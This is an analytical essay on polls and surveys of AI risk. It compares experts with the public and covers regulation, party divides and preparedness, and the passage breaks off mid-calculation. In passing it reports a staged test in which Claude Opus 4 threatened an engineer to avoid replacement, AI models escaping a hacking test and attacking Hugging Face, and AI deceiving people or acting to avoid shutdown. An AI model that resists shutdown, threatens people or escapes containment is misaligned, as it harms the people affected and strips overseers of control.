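The groups are harder to compare on extinction because the surveys asked them different questions. The institute asked experts about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. The median expert put the chance at 0.08% by 2030 and 2% by 2100 if AI progress is slow, and at 1% and 10% if it is rapid. The American polls of September 2026 asked about the destruction of humanity. They also offered answers such as "moderate" and "almost certain" instead of percentages, so a voter who calls the risk "moderate" might have the same risk in mind as an expert who puts it at 10%.

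### Timing and AI consciousness

The public expects AI to improve more slowly than experts do. The institute's panel estimated when a model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. But their near-term forecasts were similar, with all three groups expecting models to manage tasks of 3 to 3.5 hours by the end of 2026. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed.

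Members of the public also expected AI to matter less. The panel rated its likely importance by 2040 on a scale where credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8 and the rise of humans is a 10. Experts gave it an average rating of 8.06, and the public gave it 7.25. So the public's gloom doesn't seem to come from a belief that AI will soon be extremely powerful.

AI researchers and the American public make similar forecasts about AI consciousness. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults in May 2024. They defined subjective experience as perceiving and feeling things from one's own point of view, as a person does when hearing a sound or feeling pain. The median researcher put the chance that some AI system already had it at 1%, rising to 25% by 2034 and 70% by 2100. The public's medians were 5%, 30%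 and 60%. Dreksler and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups when they combined all the forecasts.

Members of the public gave a median 25% chance that AI would never have subjective experience, compared with 10% among AI researchers. Most of the public also thought an AI would need subjective experience to work as well as a human therapist or judge, or to write a complex book, while most AI researchers thought it would not.

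The two groups differed more over policy. Among the public, 41% agreed that developers should never choose to build AI with subjective experience, compared with 17% of researchers. Two-thirds of the public wanted governments to regulate such systems immediately, compared with 41% of researchers. The public was also more likely to think conscious AI would be more dangerous to humanity than other AI (59%, compared with 46% of researchers). But this 13-point gap is probably too small to explain the 24-point gap over whether developers should ever build such AI.

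### Slovic on dread and unfamiliarity

*Perception of Risk*, a 1987 article in *Science* by the psychologist Paul Slovic, gives the best-known account of why experts and lay people judge risks differently. Slovic and his colleagues had asked people to rate dozens of hazards on qualities such as how new they were and how many people they might kill at once. Two factors accounted for most of the differences between hazards.

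The first is dread, which people feel when a hazard seems uncontrollable, could kill many people at once, threatens those who never agreed to it, or benefits one group at another's expense. The second is unfamiliarity, which is high when a hazard is new, invisible, slow to cause harm and poorly understood by scientists.

In one of the studies Slovic describes, members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies. Experts ranked it 20th. X-rays came seventh on the experts' list and 22nd on the League's. The experts' rankings closely followed the number of deaths each hazard caused in a year, while lay people's followed how much they dreaded it. Ignorance of the death toll explains only part of the difference, because lay people could estimate annual deaths fairly well when asked and considered more than deaths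 when they judged risk.

AI would score highly on both factors. It is new, few people understand how it works, and most never had a say in whether companies should build it. Slovic's distinction might also explain the contradictory rows in the table. People may express dread when asked about "major harm" but estimate a probability when asked about a defined event. Experts may give a higher estimate because they can think of more ways for the event to happen. The institute's panel most often expected the event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. To test this explanation, researchers would have to ask both groups both questions and have them rate dread and unfamiliarity.

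The comparison with nuclear power is imperfect because Slovic's experts had records of deaths from X-rays and car crashes, while nobody has a comparable record for AI systems more capable than today's. Experts may still understand the technology much better than other people, but they have to estimate the risk from such systems using arguments and forecasts.

### Knowledge, values and distrust

Experts gave a higher chance of disaster than the public did, so knowledge does not reliably reduce worry, although many people in the AI industry assume that the public would be less worried if it knew more. Lack of knowledge must still explain some of the gap between the two groups, since members of the public were often unsure of their predictions.

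Experts also disagree among themselves along lines that have little to do with knowledge. In Pew's survey, 63% of male experts expected AI to be good for the country, compared with 36% of female experts. Men and women in the general public differed too, though less (22% and 12%). From these figures, about three-quarters of the experts must have been men. If half had been women, and the views of each sex had stayed the same, the expert figure would have been

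(63 + 36) ÷ 2 = 49.5%.

The gap with the public would then have been about 32 points instead of 39. Some of the apparent difference between experts and lay people therefore arises because the experts are mostly male, while the public includes both men and women.

A second explanation is that the groups have different values or different amounts to lose. McClain and colleagues found that 76% of experts expected AI to benefit them personally and 15% expected it to harm them, compared with 24% and 43% of the public. Both groups could be right, because a machine-learning engineer can earn a good living from AI while a customer service worker loses a job to it, and teaching people how AI works would not remove that difference.

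The worries that divided the groups fit this explanation. Experts and the public were about equally concerned about inaccurate information (70% and 66%) and biased decisions (55% each). But the public was more likely than experts to be highly concerned about job losses (56% compared with 25%) and people losing touch with one another (57% compared with 37%). In the 2026 panel, however, similar shares of experts (68.4%) and the public (66.7%) expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships.

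The survey on AI consciousness is further evidence that the two groups differ in their values. They made similar forecasts, but the public wanted more restrictions.

Distrust is the third explanation, but experts and the public differ on it less than one might expect. Pew found that 56% of experts and about 60% of the public worried more about too little government regulation of AI than too much. Most people in both groups also lacked confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively. People can also distrust AI companies and still be optimistic about the technology. Among experts, 60% of those at universities had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those in private business. Yet 55% of the university experts expected AI to be good for the country, only 8 points below the share in private business.

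None of these surveys can fully separate the three causes, because people who know a lot about AI also tend to profit from it. Differences in values and personal stakes seem to fit the most results. Lack of knowledge fits best where the public was unsure, as it was about truck drivers.

### Experts who disagree with each other

A headline that begins "AI experts think" can leave out a wide range of views. For an earlier project, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The concerned group, all experts on the subject, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. That is a more than 160-fold difference, far larger than any gap between experts and the public in the table.

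Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for the beliefs behind such differences. "P(doom)" is slang for someone's estimate of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. Field emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, and 111 replied. About two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers.

Respondents' answers formed two clusters. People in the first saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could turn off any AI that behaved badly, and that talk of catastrophe was overstated. People in the second saw advanced AI as an agent that might be impossible to control, and expected it to develop a drive to preserve itself. Overall, 35% of respondents agreed that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, and 51% agreed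 that AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control.

Although 43% of respondents said catastrophic risks were overstated, 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about them. These figures add up to 120%, so at least 20% of respondents must have agreed with both statements. A person can think the danger is exaggerated and still want somebody to work on it, so the division was not simply over whether to care about safety.

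Field also found that the least concerned experts knew the least about AI safety. For example, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same means, such as staying switched on. (The paper's abstract says only 21% had heard of the term, which can't be right if the other 37% knew at least a little about it.)

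Field suggests that safety researchers should start by explaining these concepts. That might help, but the finding doesn't show that learning the terms makes people more worried. Worry may instead lead people to learn the terms, since people who are already worried have more reason to read the literature than people who think safety researchers are mistaken. The survey included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship that Field had also attended. Its response rate was 10%, so it is better evidence of which beliefs go together than of how many experts hold them.

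Researchers may be becoming more cautious. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey wanted to slow or stop development of the most advanced AI. That would put them closer to the public than researchers seemed to be in 2024.

### Warnings from people who build AI

In July 2026, AI company employees published the petition *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). By 29 July it had 1,171 signatures, including those of Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta AI chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. It warns that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that AI's abilities could then grow faster than people can learn to understand or control it.

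The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that would make it possible to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They argued that competition prevents any company or country from slowing down alone. Some went further in personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted AI companies to start designing ways to coordinate without waiting for the government.

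The petition came out soon after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the attack on Hugging Face, but the attack can't be its only cause. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development on 4 June. Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's wording. A sympathetic reader could see this as rare agreement between rivals, while a suspicious one could point out that the companies had helped write a petition that left the next step to the government.

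On 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of training models there and at OpenAI, and explained why on X. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) quotes a post with 24.1 million views in which Coxon wrote that AI's own developers sincerely think it "could kill us all" by the end of the decade. Coxon added that this was "not a marketing stunt", and that senior people expressed more fear in private than to the press. *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’* (Chivers, 2026) reports Coxon's complaint that the industry had not taken in the "civilizational stakes" of rushing towards superintelligence.

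Other researchers backed Coxon within days. The safety researcher Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high" (The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*).

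These alarming statements come from well-informed people, but they aren't a survey, and researchers who are calm about AI have less reason to post about it. Coxon's "could" also covers everything from a remote possibility to a likely outcome. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel put the chance of AI killing a tenth of humanity by 2030 at 1%, even if progress is rapid. People inside the leading companies may know about unreleased models that the rest of the panel had not seen, but they also work with colleagues who share their fears.

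Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, disagreed with other executives' warnings, although Zhao and other senior Meta employees had signed the petition. Zuckerberg and the executives who issued warnings all have money at stake, so readers can't decide who is right by looking for someone without a financial interest.

Most Americans would not trust any of them. Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. The same pollster's September figure of 73% for people concerned that AI could threaten human survival shows that distrust doesn't stop people from worrying about what these leaders describe. If both figures hold for the same population, the overlap must be at least

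74% + 73% − 100% = 47%.

So nearly half of Americans, at a minimum, distrust AI leaders and also share the fear that many of those leaders have expressed.

People may believe a warning from a source they distrust if it seems to go against the speaker's interests, as when a company director admits that a product is dangerous. This effect is weaker with AI, because a warning can also advertise how powerful the product is. Listeners who think executives would issue such warnings whether or not the danger was real have little reason to change their minds, which may be why the executives' warnings did not sway conservatives in Engagious's focus groups.

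Coxon's warning is harder to dismiss on those grounds because it came with a resignation and criticism of both former employers. Signing a petition is a much smaller sacrifice, particularly when the chief executive has signed it too.

People may also respond to the speaker's character instead of the claim. Someone who thinks AI executives are reckless may doubt their estimates of extinction risk and still be alarmed that they are building something they call dangerous. Distrust would then increase concern about AI but make people less likely to accept the remedy the executives propose. Pollsters could test this by randomly attributing the same warning to a chief executive, a researcher who has resigned, or an academic with no industry ties, then asking separately about the danger and the remedy.

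### Which groups judged the pace of AI best

A group's forecasting record is one way to decide how much to trust it. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions, including his own. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what the leaders promised within six months took six to 18 months.

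The largest forecasting errors were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. He had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. He had also predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard maths problems, by the end of 2026. That was higher than most of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected, but models had reached 94% by September.

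Forecasters did better on the economy. Most expected no large effects on employment or output by now, and Todd agrees that there have been none. But they underestimated the industry's revenue. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies had reached $100 billion by July.

Forecasters did not always underestimate the pace of AI progress. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual result was 40.7%. On a test of simple computer tasks, forecasters expected 60% and models scored 72.6%. The largest error was on Cybench, a hacking test, where models beat the median forecast by 20 percentage points. These forecasts covered only 2025, while many of Todd's covered longer periods, which give small errors about the rate of progress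 more time to grow.

Todd's scoring also covers a single 18-month period in which AI progress sped up. Anyone inclined to predict fast progress would have done well, whether or not they had good reasons. Company leaders knew what their laboratories were working on, but they also had investors to impress, and habitual optimism would have made their forecasts look insightful. The benchmarks aren't independent tests of judgement either, since a forecaster who underestimates one new model will be wrong on several benchmarks at once.

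Experts sometimes disagree even about whether a forecast has come true. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several AI systems now predict events about as well as the best humans. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the test compares the AI systems with old human forecasts, and that superforecasters normally work in teams and update their predictions. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but its description of how forecasters work in practice is relevant.

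A group's accuracy about the pace of AI is only indirect evidence of its accuracy about risk. Superforecasters' predictions of AI progress were among the slowest in Todd's scoring, yet they gave a higher chance of an AI disaster by 2050 than experts did (70% versus 62%). Company leaders predicted the pace most accurately, but no one can yet score their warnings about extinction.

Pace does matter to people who think that faster progress is more dangerous. The institute's median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 10% with rapid progress and 2% with slow progress. Suppose an expert with those views starts out thinking there is a 25% chance of rapid progress and a 75% chance of slow progress. The overall risk is then

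0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 4%.

If the past 18 months persuade the expert to swap those odds, the estimate becomes

0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 2% = 8%.

The estimated risk doubles, although the expert has learned nothing new about whether people can control advanced AI. A sceptic who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% however fast AI improves could accept all of Todd's corrections without changing that estimate. Changing it would require evidence about how AI systems behave and how well people can control them, which a maths test score doesn't provide.

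## What people want done, party differences and how firm the views are

Most Americans want safety rules for AI companies and slower development, and most still say so when a pollster mentions a downside. But very few call AI the country's biggest problem. Democrats and Republicans want many of the same rules, but by September 2026 Democrats were clearly more worried. The polls are all American, so the findings may not apply elsewhere, especially those on party differences.

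### Rules and a slower pace

A Quinnipiac University poll released on 30 September 2026 found that 86% of adults supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", while 9% opposed it. On a vaguer question, 91% thought it important that the United States establish guardrails for AI, including 74% who thought it very important. "Guardrails" could mean anything from a warning label to a licence, so the question about standards is better evidence of what policy people want. It still did not specify who would write the standards or what would happen to a company that failed them.

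Quinnipiac also offered four options for what American AI companies should do about the pace of development, and 47% said they should slow down. Another 30% said they should "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated", which leaves at most 23% for the other two options. CBS News similarly summarized its September poll as showing that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

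In an AP-NORC poll, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast. The poll is among the sounder ones. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that it used a probability panel and interviewed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that about 8 in 10 thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers. About half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. Human control is an easy goal to endorse because nobody campaigns against it, but people who share that goal could still disagree about the laws meant to achieve it.

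In a late-September survey of 1,000 registered voters, 58% opposed companies building superintelligent AI, and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it (Mousicos, 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*). The survey defined superintelligent AI as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion.

Americans agree less about who should be in charge. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, only 1 in 10 voters thought the president should regulate AI. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns against uncontrolled development of superhuman AI, asked who should decide how advanced AI develops. The top three answers were international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations, with AI companies fourth. Labow reports that 23% of adults trusted the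 Democratic Party more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republican Party more, and 39% trusted neither.

### Misuse and autonomous agents

Quinnipiac found that 52% of Americans were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. These dangers call for partly different policies. To limit misuse, a government can make companies check who their customers are, require models to refuse dangerous requests, and punish people who do harm. These rules target people who intend harm, but nobody ordered the attack on Hugging Face. Preventing another attack like it depends more on secure sandboxes, live monitoring and a reliable way to shut agents down.

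Mandatory government review before release is one of the most popular proposals, but it would do little about that kind of event. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that argues for AI safety rules, surveyed 1,007 likely voters from opt-in panels. Its report, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), found that 65% preferred required government review of the most advanced models "before releasing them to the public" over voluntary review. A prototype that OpenAI never planned to sell carried out nearly all of the activity in July, so a rule triggered by release would not have applied to it.

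A badly written review requirement could even add to the danger. OpenAI's models escaped during a test of their hacking skills, so a law that requires such tests should also specify how to contain the models.

Quinnipiac made people choose between two worries, and many of them probably have both, so the 52–33 split isn't a reason to ignore agents. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 84% agreed that there was a serious risk of losing control of AI and that Congress should make sure it was addressed.

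### When a question names a cost

People may support a rule that seems to have no downsides, then drop their support once they hear of some. Pollsters have mostly mentioned two downsides, slower progress and losing ground to rivals such as China. International Business Times reports that 81% of Quinnipiac's respondents considered safety more important than staying at the forefront of AI innovation. In a 2025 Axios Harris poll, covered in The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI*, 77% wanted businesses to get AI right even if progress was slower. Balara (2025), in *Fox News Poll*, described a choice between careful development and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. The questions in AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) also included arguments about foreign competition.

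| Poll and cautious option | What the question set against it | Chose caution | Chose the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, September 2026: guardrails are important | Nothing | 91% | 7% |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026: independent standards | Slower development | 86% | 9% |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026: safety matters more | Staying at the forefront | 81% | 14% |
| Fox News, December 2025: careful development | Staying ahead of countries like China | 8 in 10 | 2 in 10 |
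| Axios Harris, 2025: get AI right | Rapid progress | 77% | 23% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026: focus on safety review | Helping American companies develop AI quickly | 69% | 19% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026: shared international standards | Several objections, including China's progress | 55% | 26% |

The cautious option gets more support in every question, but its lead is smaller when the question gives a fuller argument for the other side. The table can't show how much of that decline comes from mentioning a cost, because the policies also differ. TechRadar's *New study finds most Americans think the pace of AI development is moving too fast* reports that in Quinnipiac's March poll, 74% thought the government should do more to regulate AI. That question mentioned no cost, yet it drew 12 points less support than the independent standards did in September, when the question did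 mention one.

Two Gallup questions from 2025 come closer to a fair comparison. Public Citizen's *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026), a memo from an American campaign group, reports that 97% agreed AI safety and security should be subject to rules. When Gallup asked whether the government should maintain such rules even if AI developed more slowly, 80% said yes. The 17-point drop is noticeable but leaves a very large majority. A survey experiment that mentioned slower development to only half the respondents would properly measure how much it affects support.

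Warning people that development would slow is also a weak test of their support, since 64% think AI is developing too fast and would see a slowdown as a benefit. Competition with China should be a harder test, but fewer than half of adults rate it as highly important. None of the questions in the table asked people to give up anything of their own, such as a cheap chatbot or early access to a new medicine, so the majorities that held up under these mild tests might not hold up under a personal one.

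### Support for a ban depends on the alternative

The AI Policy Institute's survey found a larger swing than any in the table. In that survey, 63% of respondents chose a temporary ban on building AI more powerful than today's when the alternative was no regulation, but 21% chose it when the alternative was mandatory safety standards. The same people answered both questions, so at least 42% of them chose the ban over no regulation but not over standards.

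Their answers were consistent, because someone who likes safety standards best, a ban second and no regulation least would choose the ban in the first question and the standards in the second. But a campaigner could truthfully report either that 63% of voters want to ban more powerful AI or that only 21% do.

The same caution applies to the Future of Life Institute's survey, in which 64% of adults supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe. Quinnipiac offered nearly the same policy, a stop until safety can be evaluated, but only 30% chose it when they could also choose to slow down. Many supporters of a pause seem willing to accept a slowdown instead.

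Whether a poll offers a middle option can matter just as much. In a Public First poll, included in a round-up of older polls by the research group AI Impacts, 33% wanted to slow AI development, 39% wanted to keep about the same pace and 11% wanted to speed up. In a poll by YouGov and the AI Policy Institute, 82% wanted to go "slowly and deliberately" and 8% wanted to speed up. The phrase "slowly and deliberately" also suits people who are happy with the current pace, since few of them would say they want AI companies to be hasty.

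### Few people put AI first

Puck's *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), a poll for an American news outlet, asked voters to choose the biggest issue facing the country from a list of 16. Of those voters, 1% chose AI, 29% chose the cost of living and 14% chose political corruption. Adding second choices raised AI to 4% and the cost of living to 46%.

Most voters support AI regulation, but almost none consider it a priority. A member of Congress who voted against it would slightly annoy many people, which is rarely enough to lose a seat. The low priority also makes the support less firm, because people who have thought little about an issue have had little reason to test their opinion against opposing arguments.

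Puck's figures may understate how much AI matters to voters. A voter who fears losing a job to AI could have chosen "jobs and the economy", and one who blames a data centre for an electricity bill could have chosen the cost of living. The poll also came before the July incidents and the September warnings, so AI may have become a higher priority since. In the AI Policy Institute's survey that month, 74% expected AI to become a more important political issue.

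### Polls from groups with a stake

Several of these pollsters want a particular result. The Future of Life Institute and the AI Policy Institute want stricter controls on advanced AI, and Public Citizen wants a "crackdown". Anthropic, which also publishes polls, has mixed interests because it sells AI while calling for a coordinated way to slow down. Bryson Gillette, which ran the superintelligence survey, is a public affairs firm, so a finding that companies have lost the public's trust could help it win clients. By contrast, Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) states that the university pays for all its polls.

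Groups with a stake in the issue and neutral pollsters mostly agree that support for regulation is broad. The Future of Life Institute found that nearly three-quarters of adults favoured slow, heavily regulated development, and Quinnipiac later found 77% in favour of slowing or stopping. Gallup found 80% support for safety rules, close to the 78% who chose mandatory standards over no regulation in the AI Policy Institute's survey.

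The sponsors' influence is easier to see in which questions they ask and how they describe the answers. The AI Policy Institute featured the 86% who wanted a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful AI. Its report says that most policy items paired each option with the strongest objection to it, but the off-switch item asked people to agree or disagree with a statement presented without objections, which can inflate agreement. The three control statements presented this way drew 82–86% agreement, compared with 55–71% for the single proposals that came with arguments on both sides.

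Some of the institute's descriptions don't match its own data. It says in one heading that among Republicans "every oversight measure tested clears 65%", but in the full results 62% of Republicans supported required review, 61% supported government-led standards and 49% supported shared international standards. It also says that large majorities of both parties accept a local data centre if it comes with guardrails, but this seems to be based on a question in which the only alternative was a data centre without them. When voters could refuse a data centre altogether, 47% accepted a regulated one and 38% refused. To its credit, the institute published every question, so readers can catch such errors.

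Public Citizen's memo goes further beyond its evidence. It opens by claiming that voters in both parties "overwhelmingly oppose AI's development and deployment", but most of the polls it lists show support for regulation, which many supporters of AI also want. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports an October 2025 survey of 2,519 adults for the University of Wisconsin–Madison. In that survey, 61% at least somewhat supported research involving AI, and only about 27% agreed that creating AI is wrong whatever its benefits.

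The title of the Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* groups people who would allow superhuman AI under strict rules with people who would forbid it, though the two groups would be on opposite sides if Congress voted on a ban.

### A widening gap on the same side

Liberals and conservatives were about equally concerned in 2023 that AI could cause the end of humanity, but liberals have since become more concerned. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026. Among conservatives, it went from 45% to 44%.

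Liberals and Democrats are different groups, since some Democrats are moderates. People can also change what they call themselves, so the liberals of 2026 are not exactly the same group as the liberals of 2023. But a modest change in who identifies as liberal would not easily explain a 19-point rise.

Other surveys describe AI as an issue on which the parties agree. Eom and colleagues called it "relatively nonpartisan", with good reason.

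| Question | Date | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, in Public Citizen's memo: keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly | September 2025 | 88% | 79% | 9 |
| Eom and colleagues: AI is very or extremely risky for society | October 2025 | 49% | 47% | 2 |
| AI Policy Institute: the most powerful AI should have an off switch | June 2026 | 88% | 83% | 5 |
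| AI Policy Institute: a ban is better than no regulation | June 2026 | 73% | 56% | 17 |
| YouGov: the risks of AI are very serious | September 2026 | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| Labow: AI is developing too fast | September 2026 | 76% | 54% | 22 |

Majorities in both parties can lean the same way but differ in size. On the question of pace, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans gave the same answer. A writer could accurately describe that result as bipartisan concern or as a 22-point divide.

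The gap between the parties also depends on the kind of question. It is smallest on goals that almost everyone shares, such as keeping control of AI, and wider on how serious or urgent the danger is. AP and NORC found that similar shares of both parties wanted the government to prioritise human control, workers and innovation. Republicans put more weight on economic growth and competition with China, and Democrats on the environment. Someone who wants AI under human control and also wants to beat China has a reason to say the pace is about right.

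Timing may explain the rest of the party gap. Eom and colleagues also measured strong concern and found almost no gap, so the 24-point gap in YouGov's September poll can't come only from its asking about "very serious" risks. They interviewed people 11 months earlier, before the 2026 incidents and the election campaign. But the two surveys also differed in wording, answer options and samples. Only YouGov's question about the end of humanity gives a direct comparison over time, starting in 2023.

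Both reports also describe party differences in ways that don't match their own results. Eom and colleagues write in their summary that 84.2% of Republicans saw AI as at least somewhat beneficial for society, well above Democrats, but their detailed results give about 76% for Republicans and 75% for Democrats. The AI Policy Institute understated the differences, calling them "negligible" and putting its widest gap at 11 points, although its own results include the 17-point gap in the table. With about 350 people from each party, chance could explain the 5-point gap on the off switch but not the 17-point one.

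### Cues from party leaders

Voters who know little about an issue often adopt the position of a politician they trust, or reject that of one they dislike. This seems likely to happen with AI, because few people rank it as a priority and neither party has an established lead on it. Public Citizen's memo describes a November 2025 poll in which 43% of Donald Trump's voters opposed having Congress stop states from regulating AI, and 25% were in favour. About a third took neither side and might follow a politician they trust.

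The AI Policy Institute's survey offers weak evidence of such an effect, though it wasn't designed to test for one. When told that White House officials were considering an executive order to create a formal safety review for advanced AI, 64% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans supported the review. When another question offered a formal review "similar to how new drugs are reviewed", without mentioning the White House, 76% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans chose it. Democratic support was 12 points lower for the version linked to Trump's White House, while Republican support was almost the same for both.

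The questions also differed in format and in the arguments they included, so the comparison is only suggestive. But a third result is consistent with it. When the survey described a bill to protect AI whistleblowers as bipartisan and named a senator from each party, 68% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans supported it.

By October, Trump was arguing against a slowdown, saying it would give China an advantage. If he persuaded one in five of the Republicans who thought AI was developing too fast, the share of Republicans with that view would fall from 54% to about 43%. The gap with Democrats would then grow from 22 points to 33, even if no Democrat changed their mind. Democrats might also become more worried simply because Trump was not, which might explain the rise among liberals since 2023. Partisan news outlets, which already describe different AI dangers, could strengthen both effects.

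Cues have limited influence, though, since more than half of Republicans thought AI development was too fast even though Trump's opposition to regulating it was well known. Fortune reports that 67% of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but many of them probably disapprove of most things he does, so the figure is weak evidence of what they would prefer. Republican leaders also disagree among themselves. Conservatives in Engagious's focus groups responded strongly to the Hugging Face attack, so a Republican who campaigned on controlling AI might find receptive voters.

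### AI in the November midterms

Before the vote, there was some reason to expect AI to matter, but stronger reason to expect its effect to be small. Public Citizen's memo cites a January 2024 poll in which 76% of voters, including 71% of Republicans, preferred a candidate who supported regulating AI. But real candidates also differ on taxes, immigration and abortion. In October, Mousicos suggested that fear of superintelligence could sway the midterms, based on a survey that measured opposition to building it, which is a poor guide to how people vote.

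At Puck's figure of 1%, a congressional race with 200,000 voters would include 2,000 who consider AI the biggest issue. If three-quarters of them vote for the candidate who favours stricter rules, that candidate wins the group by 1,500 votes to 500. The net advantage is 1,000 votes, or half a percentage point of the total. This overstates AI's effect, because it assumes that the 2,000 would otherwise have split evenly, when many would have backed the same candidate anyway. AI could decide a very close race on those numbers, but not a national election.

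Nor did either party have much to gain by raising a subject on which neither had a lead.

Pre-election polls can show only what voters intended or cared about. Evidence that AI affected votes would have to come from surveys that asked people afterwards why they voted, and for whom, or from comparing similar districts where AI was and wasn't a major local issue. Data centres offer the best chance of such a comparison because they are in particular places and candidates took sides on them. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, 63% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans preferred banning a local data centre to allowing one with no AI rules. But a candidate who won on that issue might have won because voters were worried about electricity bills, which would not be a mandate on AI safety.

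## Whether the public is prepared for advanced AI

Most Americans want safety rules for AI companies, and many fear what the companies are building, but how prepared they are depends on the protections they have. Worry doesn't seem to keep people from using AI. According to Rutgers, 48% of Americans who use AI every day are worried about it, compared with 50% of all adults.

Preparedness has four parts: knowledge of what AI can do, protective habits, institutions that can respond, and agreed policy. Researchers can test each of them, but the news often reports figures that measure something easier to test.

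| Part | A fair test | Weaker evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | People can tell what current systems can and can't do | People say they understand AI |
| Habits | People check an answer, or call back before sending money | People say that checking matters |
| Institutions | An agency or company quickly spots and contains an incident, real or simulated | It has a written plan |
| Agreed policy | A law or signed rule states who must do what | Voters support regulation |

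Strength in one part of preparedness can make up for weakness in another. Someone who knows nothing about encryption is safe enough banking online if the bank and the browser maker do their jobs. It is harder for a customer's knowledge to make up for a bank's failures, because customers can't fix the bank's software.

### What people know about AI's abilities

*Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), Bryson Gillette's survey of 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute, includes the test of public knowledge most relevant to AI safety. Respondents saw a list of abilities and said whether AI already had each one, would gain it within a certain number of years, or never would. Many knew that AI can translate and recommend films, and that it can't feel genuine emotions or run a successful company. Just under half knew that it can deceive people, and fewer knew that it can act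 to avoid a shutdown.

The institute, an advocacy group, set the answer key. This hardly matters for some items, such as the one on emotions, where the key matches the view of most of the AI researchers whom Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed. The item on shutdown is more debatable because much of the evidence in autumn 2025 came from staged tests, such as the one in which Claude Opus 4 threatened an engineer to avoid replacement. A respondent who knew about such tests but doubted that they applied to ordinary use could reasonably have answered "within 2–3 years" and been marked wrong.

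Bryson Gillette sorted people by how many of 16 answers they got right. 24% scored high (12–16), 61% moderate (8–11) and 15% low (0–7). "Moderate" is a generous label. If each item comes down to whether AI can do the thing today, a person could answer by tossing a coin. There are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible sequences of heads and tails, and the chance of getting 8, 9, 10 or 11 right is

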